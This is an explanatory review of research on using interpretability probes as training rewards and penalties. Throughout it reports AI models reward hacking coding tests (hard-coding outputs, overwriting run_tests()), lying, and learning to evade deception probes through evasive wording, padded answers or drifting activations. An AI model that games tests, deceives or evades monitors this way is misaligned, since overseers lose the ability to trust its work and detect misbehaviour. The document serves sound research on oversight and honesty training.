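Ranking works only if individual answers show the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a favourable case, in which OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO. The researchers used a probe to find the responsible pairs among the 378,000 in the training data. In many of them, the preferred answer plainly complied and the rejected answer refused. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected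 answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematical ability.

The same approach did little against sycophancy in Fel and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 3 7B, where removing 30,000 pairs chosen by a probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. The model became more sycophantic during DPO, even though a language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1 per cent of the data, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. The increase probably came from a general difference between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers, which is not visible in any single pair.

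Penalizing how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of DPO's other gains. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still separated sycophantic from other answers perfectly.

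## A deception probe as a reward penalty in coding tasks

Fel and colleagues found that a probe stayed more reliable when no gradient passed through it, as when the trainer only subtracts the probe's score from the reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of penalty on coding tasks where a model could cheat, and strong enough settings reliably produced honest models. A later study used a similar probe but restrained the model's outputs much less, and it had far less success.

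### A task that rewards cheating

In each task, the model writes a short Python function, and the prompt includes the test that determines the reward. One task is to compute the sum of the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and its test checks that the result for n = 2 is 28. A correct function returns n²(2n² − 1), but a function that returns 28 for every input also passes. Writing the second function is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Taufeeque and colleagues withheld further tests to distinguish the two functions. As *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* explains, they also penalised long answers, so the hard-coded function earned more reward than the correct one.

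The probe's training data contained no examples of this kind of cheating, because the aim was to discourage deception whose form the developer doesn't know in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the linear probe on chats in which a model states something true or false. They appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to each chat, and used the activation of "Yes" as the probe's input. Because this word is the same in both classes, the probe has to rely on information that the activation carries from the earlier text. One version of the training data contained simple facts, and another combined several deception datasets. Before reinforcement learning, such probes separated hard-coded from honest answers with an AUROC of about 0.99.

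Training then maximises

average of [r(y) − α s(y)] − β KL(P‖P₀)

where y is an answer, r(y) its task reward (for example, 1 for passing the test) and s(y) the probe's penalty, computed from the activations of the model in training. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalty and of the pull towards the original model P₀. The trainer usually estimates this KL divergence on answers that the trained model writes. It is therefore largest when the model writes text that the original model would almost never have written.

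### Four outcomes

*The Obfuscation Atlas* distinguishes an honest model from three kinds of cheating model by running each answer through both the original and the trained model and applying the probe to each. If the probe flags the text only in the original model, the activations have changed. If it flags the text in neither, the wording itself gets past the probe.

| Outcome | What the model writes | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
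|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A real solution | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Blatant deception | A hard-coded answer | Flagged | Flagged |
| Obfuscated activations | A hard-coded answer | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Obfuscated policy | A hard-coded answer, usually with a justification | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The word "policy" here means the probabilities with which the model writes each possible answer.

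Taufeeque and colleagues found obfuscated policies when they added the penalty. Gemma-3-12B followed one hard-coded function with repeated praise for its own answer, including a score of 100 and a smiley. Gemma-3-27B wrote that returning the expected output directly was common practice. Llama-3-70B included a warning to the user that its function was a hack and would pass only the one test. By the end of training, such answers often had lower probe scores than honest solutions.

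The Llama answer fits the label badly because the model cheated on the task but told the user so, and "Yes" would have been a true answer to the question about truthfulness. A deception probe that does not flag this text has arguably made no mistake. The developer wanted to stop hard-coding but penalised lying about it, so this model could avoid the penalty by hard-coding openly.

### Drift with and without the penalty

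Obfuscated activations appeared even when training used no probe. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, reinforcement learning on these tasks lowered the AUROC of the general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding the penalty didn't increase this drift. New deception probes, fitted to the trained model's activations on the same general data, also failed. But a new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding separated them perfectly from honest code.

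So the models still represented the difference between the two kinds of code, but no longer in the way they represented lying. The likely reason is that they came to treat hard-coding as acceptable, since the share of responses endorsing it rose from 10–40 per cent to 45–65 per cent. If a model treats hard-coding as a proper solution, its "Yes" is not a lie by its own standards, so a probe for lying would not flag it.

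This also explains why refitting the probe during training had little effect on how many models ended up honest. A refitted probe would still measure lying in general, which was no longer linked to hard-coding. Refitting mattered much more in the experiments on harmful answers, where the gradient passed through the probe.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) computed directions for concepts such as "taking a shortcut" and "deception" from pairs of general sentences, before and after reinforcement learning on a coding task with a loophole. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. This shows only that the model represents those general sentences as before, so it does not contradict the finding of drift. The model's activations on hard-coded answers can move away from the deception direction even if the direction itself stays the same.

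### The settings that produced honesty

Raising either α or β produced more honest models, and at β = 0.1 the probe penalty did so reliably. When α and β were both high enough, the models passed all the tests about as often as models trained with no incentive to hard-code. This held for all four models.

The relation that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive direct preference optimisation helps explain why both terms matter. Solved for the best policy, with the divergence summed over the whole answer, it is

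P(y) = P₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward after the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the original model hard-codes once in a thousand answers and gains a point by doing so. Hard-coding would then take over, unless the probe's penalty cancels the gain. A strange justification that gets past the probe keeps the full gain, but if the original model would write it only once in ten million answers, it stays rare. At β = 0.01, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰, and even the strangest successful justification would win in the end.

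Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula describes where the pressure leads, not what a given run will reach.

### Why the reward doesn't act on the activations directly

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward gives the model no direct incentive to change its activations while writing the same text. The argument rests on how policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute their updates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard derivation. The average reward is

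J = Σ P(y) R(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. Since ∇P = P ∇ln P, its gradient is

∇J = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇ln P(y) = average of R(y) Σₜ ∇ln P(yₜ | earlier tokens)

The trainer estimates this average from a sample of answers. With the probe's penalty included, each sampled answer contributes

(r(y) − α s(y)) Σₜ ∇ln P(yₜ | earlier tokens)

The probe's score is part of the multiplier in front, so it changes only how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that text.

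The derivation treats each text's reward as fixed, which isn't quite true here because the score depends on the activations of the model being trained. The full gradient therefore also includes the second term in Fel and colleagues' formula, which here is −α times the average of ∇s. Policy-gradient training omits this term because it never differentiates the reward.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The later layers use only h₁, and the model cheats more often when h₁ is high. The probe's score is h₁ + h₂. A gradient through the probe would lower both coordinates, and lowering h₂ would evade the probe without changing the model's behavior. If the penalty is instead part of the reward, h₂ gets no gradient because it doesn't affect the probability of any text. The penalty lowers h₁, which makes the model cheat less often.

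### The objection

One critic replies that this makes reinforcement learning sound safer than it is. The activations are as much a part of the policy as the output, since they determine every token. Reinforcement learning is meant for cases with no useful gradient, and it still finds high-reward behaviour in them. If some cheating answers escape the probe, the update makes them more probable. Even a probe that missed only one cheating answer in 10,000 might not be good enough, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to do things they previously managed less often than that. The slower pressure also lets cheating persist for longer, which gives the model more time to find a version that the probe misses. On this view, the experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas* look good mainly because the training was short.

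The critic is right about evasion through wording, as Taufeeque and colleagues found themselves. But the objection needs a further argument to cover evasion through activations alone, because more training won't move h₂ in any particular direction if no text depends on it. The rotations described earlier show how much of a network can change without affecting its text.

A real network rarely separates the two coordinates so neatly. A feature like h₁ may influence many texts, some honest and some not. Penalising the texts that accompany it weakens the feature everywhere, so the probe's score can also drop for cheating answers that the model still writes for other reasons. The gradient has no term that directly rewards this drop, but it can happen in every update.

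*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* accepts the policy-gradient argument but cites evidence of such a side effect. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30 per cent of the evasion remained, so changed activations must have caused that part. Their models had no honest way to earn the reward, so the test was harsher than a coding task that the model can sometimes solve.

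### A penalty that did shift activations

Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) provide stronger evidence in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 400 steps and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The model is told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will check its solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one and can approve any answer. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

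The probe was trained on general deception data, much of it also used in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and was applied to the model being trained. An answer the probe flagged lost 3 points, the same number a correct solution earned. In most runs the model still learned to cheat, and it ended up solving slightly fewer problems than the original model.

Wong and colleagues measured drift as the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Scores run from 0 to 1. The models first learned to cheat with text that the probe missed. Their activations shifted only later, when cheating was already common, and the average drift reached −0.24.

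Two further results suggest that the penalty caused the drift. First, the drift was concentrated at the probed layer, 22, and at nearby layer 18. Similar probes showed no drift at layer 9 and slightly higher scores at layers 27 and 35. Second, when Wong and colleagues used the same probe to discard flagged answers instead of penalising them, some runs still cheated but the activations didn't drift, so cheating alone doesn't explain the drift.

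In the most worrying run, the model never cheated. The probe, set to a more sensitive threshold, at first wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of the answers. By the end it flagged almost none, and the activations had drifted by −0.2. When Wong and colleagues then gave the trained model a stored set of cheating answers, the probe flagged only 48 per cent of them, down from 89 per cent before the run. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have judged the run a complete success, even though the probe had become much less able to detect later cheating.

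One would expect this if a feature like h₁ also appears in honest answers, because the penalty would then weaken the feature even when there is no cheating to discourage.

The results don't refute the derivation, which rules out only direct pressure, but they show that indirect pressure can be large enough to matter. Wong and colleagues used a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, a hundredth of the value at which Taufeeque and colleagues reliably got honest models. If both implementations scale the divergence in the same way, the penalty only weakly constrained Wong and colleagues' model to stay close to its original behaviour. Nobody has repeated the November study with a strong KL term, which would be the most informative next experiment.

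### When cheating still pays

Evasion isn't the only reason the penalty failed. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3 more. Let D be the share of cheating answers that the probe flags, F the share of honest attempts that it flags, and s the share of problems that the model can solve. On average, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − 3D and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3F. Honesty therefore pays better only if

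D − F > 1 − s

Cheating typically began when the model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems. At that point, the gap between D and F had to exceed 0.65 for cheating to have a lower expected reward than an honest attempt. On stored coding answers, the deception probe flagged 51 per cent of the cheats and about 10 per cent of the other answers, a gap of 0.41. Cheating therefore had the higher expected reward even before the model learned to evade the probe.

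Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. With a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, which has a gap of 0.8, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A monitor that was right 70 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.4, almost the same as the probe's, but it suppressed cheating at least as well as the probe and left the model better at programming. Because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit, this comparison suggests that evasion made the probe's results worse.

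The formula also shows why easier problems help. A higher s raises the expected reward for honesty, and on problems that the model never solves, cheating earns more reward unless the probe makes no mistakes. Among runs without a monitor, 60 per cent cheated on the easiest set of problems and 100 per cent on the hardest. Wu and Tang likewise found that their models began cheating sooner when fewer correct answers were allowed to contribute to each update.

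### Stronger penalties, screening and narrower probes

Doubling the penalty doubles the left side of the inequality. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, monitors that contributed more to the reward suppressed cheating better (a correlation of −0.65), but stronger probe penalties also came with somewhat more drift. When they doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed. This was also proxy gaming, but it was easy to notice, because the models wrote worthless code that the probe happened not to flag, such as a function that returned its own input.

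Screening avoids drift by dropping flagged answers from the update, but this also means it doesn't discourage cheating. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful cheats, so the model could still earn reward for correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. From there, it could easily learn to overwrite the tests without solving the problem.

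A probe fitted to cheating answers from the same task worked much better. Wong and colleagues took these answers from three earlier runs that had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, none cheated and the activations didn't drift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations drifted by −0.32. The developer also has to have seen the cheating already to build such a probe.

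*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, reported no cheating in any of three runs with a probe penalty. The runs lasted only 200 steps. That probe was also fitted to cheating on the same kind of problem, so the result is a success for task-specific probes but provides little evidence about general deception probes.

Wu and Tang got good results from a more general signal on much the same loophole. They scored each answer along their "shortcut" direction and standardised the scores within each group of 16 answers to the same prompt. For answers with a standardised score z above 0, they multiplied the reward by

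1 − 2σ(z)

The penalty is harsher than a discount, which is what the paper calls it. The multiplier is 0 for an answer just above the group's average, and at z = 1 it turns a reward of 3.5 into −1.6. The share of answers that cheated fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. With the intervention, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 1.2 per cent without it and 15.2 per cent when trained without the loophole.

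Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying left cheating rates of 64.8 and 47.8 per cent. The scores may partly reflect the sentence pairs used to find the direction, several of which describe gaming a metric or an evaluator. Wu and Tang also didn't report whether activations drifted in the models trained with the modified reward, so their figures can't be used to settle the disagreement between the other two studies.

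Wong and colleagues applied their lessons to two further tasks by combining a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and screening. One task was a medical chat in which the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The simple probe penalty had no effect there. The improved version cut such answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points.

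The combination reduced cheating by only 9 points when the model padded biographies with invented facts. The probe caught 68 per cent of the invented facts in its own dataset but only about 30 per cent of the cheating answers that emerged in training. After similar improvements, a language model that judged the text reduced cheating by 86.2 points. On the coding task, however, training against one text judge made cheating answers harder to detect for three other judges that were not used in training.

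### Why longer answers defeated simple probes

Before settling on their final design, Wong and colleagues tried logistic probes that averaged the activations over an answer or used only its last token. The models easily evaded both as their answers grew longer during training.

A model can evade an averaging probe by adding harmless text. Suppose 40 tokens of cheating code each score 3 and every other token scores −1. In an answer of 100 tokens, the average is 0.6 and the probe flags it. If the model adds 100 tokens of harmless explanation, the average falls to −0.2 and the answer passes, with the cheating code unchanged. A last-token probe depends on what the final activation retains from earlier text, and added text puts that activation further from the code. The model can evade either probe this way without changing how it represents cheating.

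The final design, adapted from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, learns how much weight to give each token. If the weights are proportional to e⁵ for the cheating tokens and to 1 for the others, the answer scores 2.9 at 200 tokens and 2.8 at 400, so padding barely lowers the score. All the main experiments used this design, so the drift and evasive wording that Wong and colleagues found had to get past a probe that already handled long answers.

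## Probes as rewards and labels for honest and factual answers

Wong and colleagues computed their penalty from the activations of the model in training, and those activations drifted. A trainer can avoid this by running the probe on an unchanged copy of the model, because the model in training can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. Two studies used this method to target plausible lies and false statements in long factual answers, which human judges can't easily detect. Some models trained with the lie-detecting probe learned to word their lies so that it missed them.

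### How a lie detector changes the labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, assume two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't recognise lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise and reject them. The developer buys a small number of expensive labels, fits a linear probe to them, and then sends the answers the probe flags to the expensive labellers and the rest to the cheap ones.

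Cundy and Gleave generated DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains a list of facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions a 12 per cent rise in use. The probe takes the final token's activation at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its input. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 when fitted to 5 per cent of the conversations.

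Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by giving a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the detector misses 2, and a lie that it catches −1. The chance that the labellers prefer the truthful answer is

P(truth preferred) = e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie))

Under the paper's rewards, a lie that the detector misses beats the truth in 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lie that it catches beats the truth in 12 per cent. (The paper gives 5 per cent for caught lies, which doesn't follow from its rewards.) The detector could have learned from unpaired answers, but these comparisons need a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question.

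A reward model then learns to predict the labellers' choices from the text, and its scores serve as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, discourages the model from diverging from a reference model that Cundy and Gleave had first fine-tuned on the preferred answers. They used the detector only for labelling and ran it on the original model's activations.

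### When lying still pays

Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 lies. The caught lies earn −80 in total and the missed ones earn 40, so the average is −0.4 per lie, compared with 1 for an honest answer. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the average is

2 − 3t

which exceeds 1 only if t is below one third. A model that lies indiscriminately would therefore do better to be honest, even against a rather poor detector.

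But a model that can predict which lies the detector will miss does better. If it lies on only those 20 questions and answers the other 80 honestly, it earns 40 + 80 = 120, compared with 100 for complete honesty. Some of its predictions can be wrong without making lying worse than honesty. If the detector misses 20 of its lies and catches 10, it earns 30 on those 30 questions, the same as it would for honest answers. If it could word every lie like the ones the detector misses, it would earn 200 by lying on all 100 questions. Raising the detector's accuracy makes such lies harder to find, but the policy with the highest reward still tells any that remain.

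The language model can learn to do this only if the reward model scores missed lies higher than caught ones. Lies overall win about 24 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.73), so a reward model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds would score all lies below truthful answers. A less accurate detector leaves more missed lies in the training data, which makes the features they share easier to learn.

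### How often the trained models lied

The table gives the share of deceptive answers on held-out questions.

| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | KL coefficient β | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90% |
| GRPO | about 68% | high | close to 0 |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | all values tested | below 10% |

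The original model lied in 22 per cent of its answers. With GRPO, the lying rate rose above 85 per cent when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 per cent of lies. Lying indiscriminately would have increased the reward only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies, so these models must have learned which lies it missed.

When Cundy and Gleave trained a better reward model, using the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices, models turned to lying even with more accurate detectors than before. With a detector that caught 70 per cent of lies, this reward model recognised about 55 per cent of the lies the detector missed, and about 90 per cent of the trained model's answers were deceptive. With a detector that caught 88 per cent, the reward model recognised 35 per cent of the missed lies, and about 25 per cent of answers were deceptive.

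The KL penalty mattered most with the weaker detectors. At β = 0.001, the model answered every question with the same template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with vague phrases about the topic. A strong penalty rules out such improbable answers.

DPO was safer, probably because it trains on pre-written answers, as in the toxicity study, so the model never generates new lies during training. The model mostly learned the labellers' general preference for truthful answers. The reference model was already fairly honest, so a less honest starting model might behave differently under either algorithm.

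The detector scored answers using the original model's activations, so the trained models could evade it only through their wording. Cundy and Gleave illustrated this with a lie they wrote using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately". The detector gave it a 7 per cent chance of being a lie, compared with over 99.9 per cent for a plain version. The trained models used evasive language and partial truths. Many of their lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

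### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 for every size. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 per cent for the largest. They trained the largest model only once.

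These figures may overstate evasion. In the final test, a lie counted as detected only if it scored above 0.999, so some "undetected" lies would have triggered the more sensitive detector used for labelling. Larger models also did better partly because their reference versions lied less before reinforcement learning.

For the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted a new probe to each trained model's activations. The new probe missed about as many lies as the original probe did on the original model's activations. This is evidence that the trained models evaded the detector through their wording, and that their activations had not changed in a way that hid lies from the old probe.

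The detector was less practical on unfamiliar data because it raised more false alarms, each of which uses up an expensive label. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of lies, a probe fitted to DolusChat flagged 0.3 per cent of honest Llama answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 3.7 and 14 per cent for probes fitted to two other datasets. For Qwen models, the false alarm rate rose from 1.9 per cent to between 43 and 67 per cent.

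A cheaper variant rejects every flagged answer without consulting the labeller, so it penalises truthful answers that are flagged by mistake. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests, lying increased again when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies and false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even when the detector flagged about half of the honest answers. The variant did about as well as the full procedure.

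The full procedure saves money mainly when lies are rare. In Cundy and Gleave's setting, half of 120,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and flags 1 per cent of honest answers sends 48,600 answers to the expensive labellers. Checking that many answers at random would be enough to remove the incentive to lie indiscriminately. If only a tenth of the answers are lies, a cheaper detector needs 18,000 expensive labels in total, including those used to train it. With that many random checks instead, a lie would receive an average reward of about 1.5, which would leave an incentive to lie.

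### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

DolusChat's prompts contain the relevant facts, but a model answering from memory may not have them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or withdraw its own false claims. Checking a claim normally takes a web search, which is too expensive to repeat millions of times in reinforcement learning, so they trained probes to predict the result of the check.

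They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to check about five million claims from Gemma's answers to some 21,000 questions. Gemini found 23 per cent of the claims unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw those claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. They trained the probes on these individual grades, so they didn't need an ideal correction for each claim. Ideal corrections would have been hard to collect from Gemma, since only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections succeeded.

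Training then proceeds in four steps.

1. The model answers a question, and one probe finds the parts of the answer that make checkable claims.
2. Another probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. The program selects claims with an estimate of at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times for each claim.
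4. One of two reward probes, for corrections or for retractions, estimates the chance that the continuation succeeds.

The original Gemma also judges the text. An unreadable continuation gets a reward of −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. Otherwise, the reward for a correction is the probe's estimate, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so to stop the model from retracting everything, the trainer calculates their reward by subtracting λ from the estimate and multiplying the result by 0.65. The trainer raises λ whenever retractions exceed 40 per cent of the total. If the estimate is 0.8, a correction gets 0.8, while a retraction gets 0.52 at λ = 0 and 0.39 at λ = 0.2.

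### What the unchanged copy prevents

During training, all four probes take their activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. If h₀(y) is the copy's activation for a text y, the reward depends on

s(h₀(y))

and changing the trained model's parameters has no effect on h₀(y). Suppose the model writes a false correction that scores 0.2. However much its own activations change, the same words will still score 0.2, and it can earn more only by writing something else. In the coding experiments, the policy-gradient update put no direct pressure on the activations, but drift could still lower the penalty. Here drift has no effect on the reward.

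Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The experiment can't show this, because changing the representations would not have increased the model's reward.

Using the copy also doesn't guarantee that the probes will keep working on the trained model, because training can still change that model's activations as a side effect. Prasad and colleagues tested this by generating 32 continuations for each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose one. With activations from the copy, the chosen continuation properly corrected or retracted 55.5 per cent of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 55.3 per cent with activations from the trained model. This test depends only on how the probes rank continuations, so a uniform shift in the scores would not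 affect the result. But the probes that find false claims use a fixed threshold, and they caught 61 per cent of false claims in the trained model's answers, compared with 62 per cent in the original model's.

### The fall in false claims

The main result, a 58 per cent reduction in false claims, includes help from the probes after training. The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8, a reduction of 10 per cent. When the program inserted corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, the number fell to 9.6, because the model became more careful or avoided building on earlier errors. Subtracting the 3.1 false claims that the insertions corrected or retracted, and adding the 0.9 true claims they wrongly challenged, gives 7.4.

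Using the same probes and insertions with the untrained model cut false claims by 31 per cent. With the trained model, the reduction was 57 per cent using one continuation per claim, so choosing the best of 32 added little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded continuations gave a 39 per cent reduction in a single run.

The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without insertions, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. On ten standard benchmarks, the biggest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, and no other score moved by more than a point. But these tests may have missed some damage. The original model scored only 23 per cent on MATH in this set-up, while Google reports 84 per cent, so the set-up probably failed to measure much of the model's ability.

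Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,000.

The reward never favoured maintaining a claim, even when the probe had flagged a true one. As a side effect, the share of these true claims that the model stood by fell from between 29 and 44 per cent before training to at most about 0.1 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to treat being asked about a claim as proof that the claim was false. In about 3 per cent of answers with insertions, a mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model corrected a detail about a real court case, then said it had never heard of the case, and kept retracting whatever it wrote next.

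### Different rewards, different ways to game them

In Cundy and Gleave's study, an undetected lie earns more than the truth because the reward includes the cheap labellers' mistake. Evasion therefore earns the most reward, and a strong KL penalty or limited exploration only keeps the model from finding that policy. Prasad and colleagues base the reward on a probe's estimate of whether a correction or retraction succeeds, so a false correction earns a high reward only if the probe misjudges it. A model that doesn't know the right answer can also earn up to 0.62 by admitting this, which gives it less reason to deceive. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probe scores as correct.

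The model may also earn reward by making vague corrections. In one example, it replaced an invented citation with a claim that numerous studies supported the general point, and Gemini graded this as a successful correction. The claim was true but gave the reader no source to check. A stricter text judge limits the reward for unspecific corrections to 0.65, which reduces the incentive to make them but doesn't remove it.

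Cundy and Gleave's results are easier to trust because GPT-4o judged the final answers against the facts in the prompt, without using the detector. It agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could do this only because the prompt contained the truth, so a monitor reading the text could also have caught these lies. The experiments don't show how well the detector would work on lies about information that such a monitor can't see, where a probe would be most useful.

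Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to provide the labels for the probes and to grade the final answers, with largely the same instructions. A wrong correction that Gemini accepts could therefore raise both the reward and the reported result. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, but they don't report how often their judgments matched Gemini's. Having people check a random sample of corrections from before and after training would show whether the model had become more accurate or only better at producing wrong corrections that Gemini accepts.

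## The dispute over training on model internals

All these studies needed a measure of success that was not used in training. Critics of training on activations fear that a developer who does it will eventually have no such measure left, and they would keep every tool for reading a model's internals out of training. Their opponents think this gives up a promising method before anyone has measured how much harm it does.

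### The case for a ban

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the techniques people use to analyse that process. His reason, which Byrnes (2026) quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, is that people use these techniques to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and a model trained on them learns to defeat them, so its developers lose track of what it is doing "in exactly the ways you most need to know". Byrnes also quotes an earlier version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both thoughts that are more aligned and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

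Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models deceive their users, and a probe flags 18 of them with no false alarms. A developer who uses the probe only for inspection discards those 18 and keeps 82 models, of which 2 deceive. Another developer trains the 18 until they pass the probe. If 12 become honest and 6 learn to evade the probe, 8 of the 100 models still deceive. Training has cut deception by more than half, but all 100 models now pass, so the probe can't identify the remaining 8.

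The second developer may not notice the loss, because the score also falls when training succeeds. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the model never cheated, but by the end the probe caught only about half as many stored cheating answers as before.

*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the pressure to evade comes from rewarding the model for completing tasks. When a concept helps with those tasks, the rewards still favour using it even though the trainer punishes its use.

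### Nanda's case for research

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects the ban in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thinks not finding out would be a clear mistake. He later co-wrote the November coding study with Wong and Engels.

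Some goals that are hard to specify through behaviour might be easier to specify through a model's internals. For example, a trainer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, or to behave well even when it doesn't suspect a test. Two models that differ in these respects can write the same text, so a reward based on text can't distinguish them, but a probe on their activations might.

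Nanda also objects to a double standard. All training puts pressure on some proxy for what the developer wants. This is currently considered acceptable for a model's behaviour and bad for its written reasoning, and hardly anyone tries it on the internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals differently, and thinks whether to do so depends on facts nobody yet knows.

Nanda's most specific argument is about how strongly training will push a model to break a probe. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. The probe therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by breaking it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, breaking the probe only has to be harder than behaving that way. Nanda reports that this worked to some extent in CAFT, a paper he co-wrote about deleting unwanted concept directions during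 fine-tuning. The honesty experiment on Qwen also fits this argument, since that model already told the truth when nobody pressed it to lie.

He also expects the risk to depend on what the model is being trained to do. Training it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture would probably do little harm to later audits. Training it not to cheat is riskier, because this might damage the developer's ability to detect deception in general.

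### Whether refitting makes things worse

Nanda is more worried about refitted probes than frozen ones. He expects that a developer who trains a model against a frozen probe could probably fit another afterwards. Refitting the probe during training, say every 100 steps, would probably change behaviour more effectively but might leave a model whose activations no probe can read.

A commenter questioned the distinction, arguing that if a refitted probe still works after the model has shifted its activations once, this shows that the model tends to move the property in ways a new linear probe can follow. The next round then seems about as risky as the first. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

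Even a small risk per refit accumulates over many refits. If each refit had an independent 1 per cent chance of pushing the property into a form that probes miss, the chance of this happening at least once would be 39 per cent over 50 refits and 95 per cent over 300. Nobody knows the real risk, and it may not be constant. Refitting after every update left harmfulness readable in Mistral and Llama, but those runs lasted at most 50 updates. In the small network trained against a constantly refitted probe, the variable did become hidden from linear probes.

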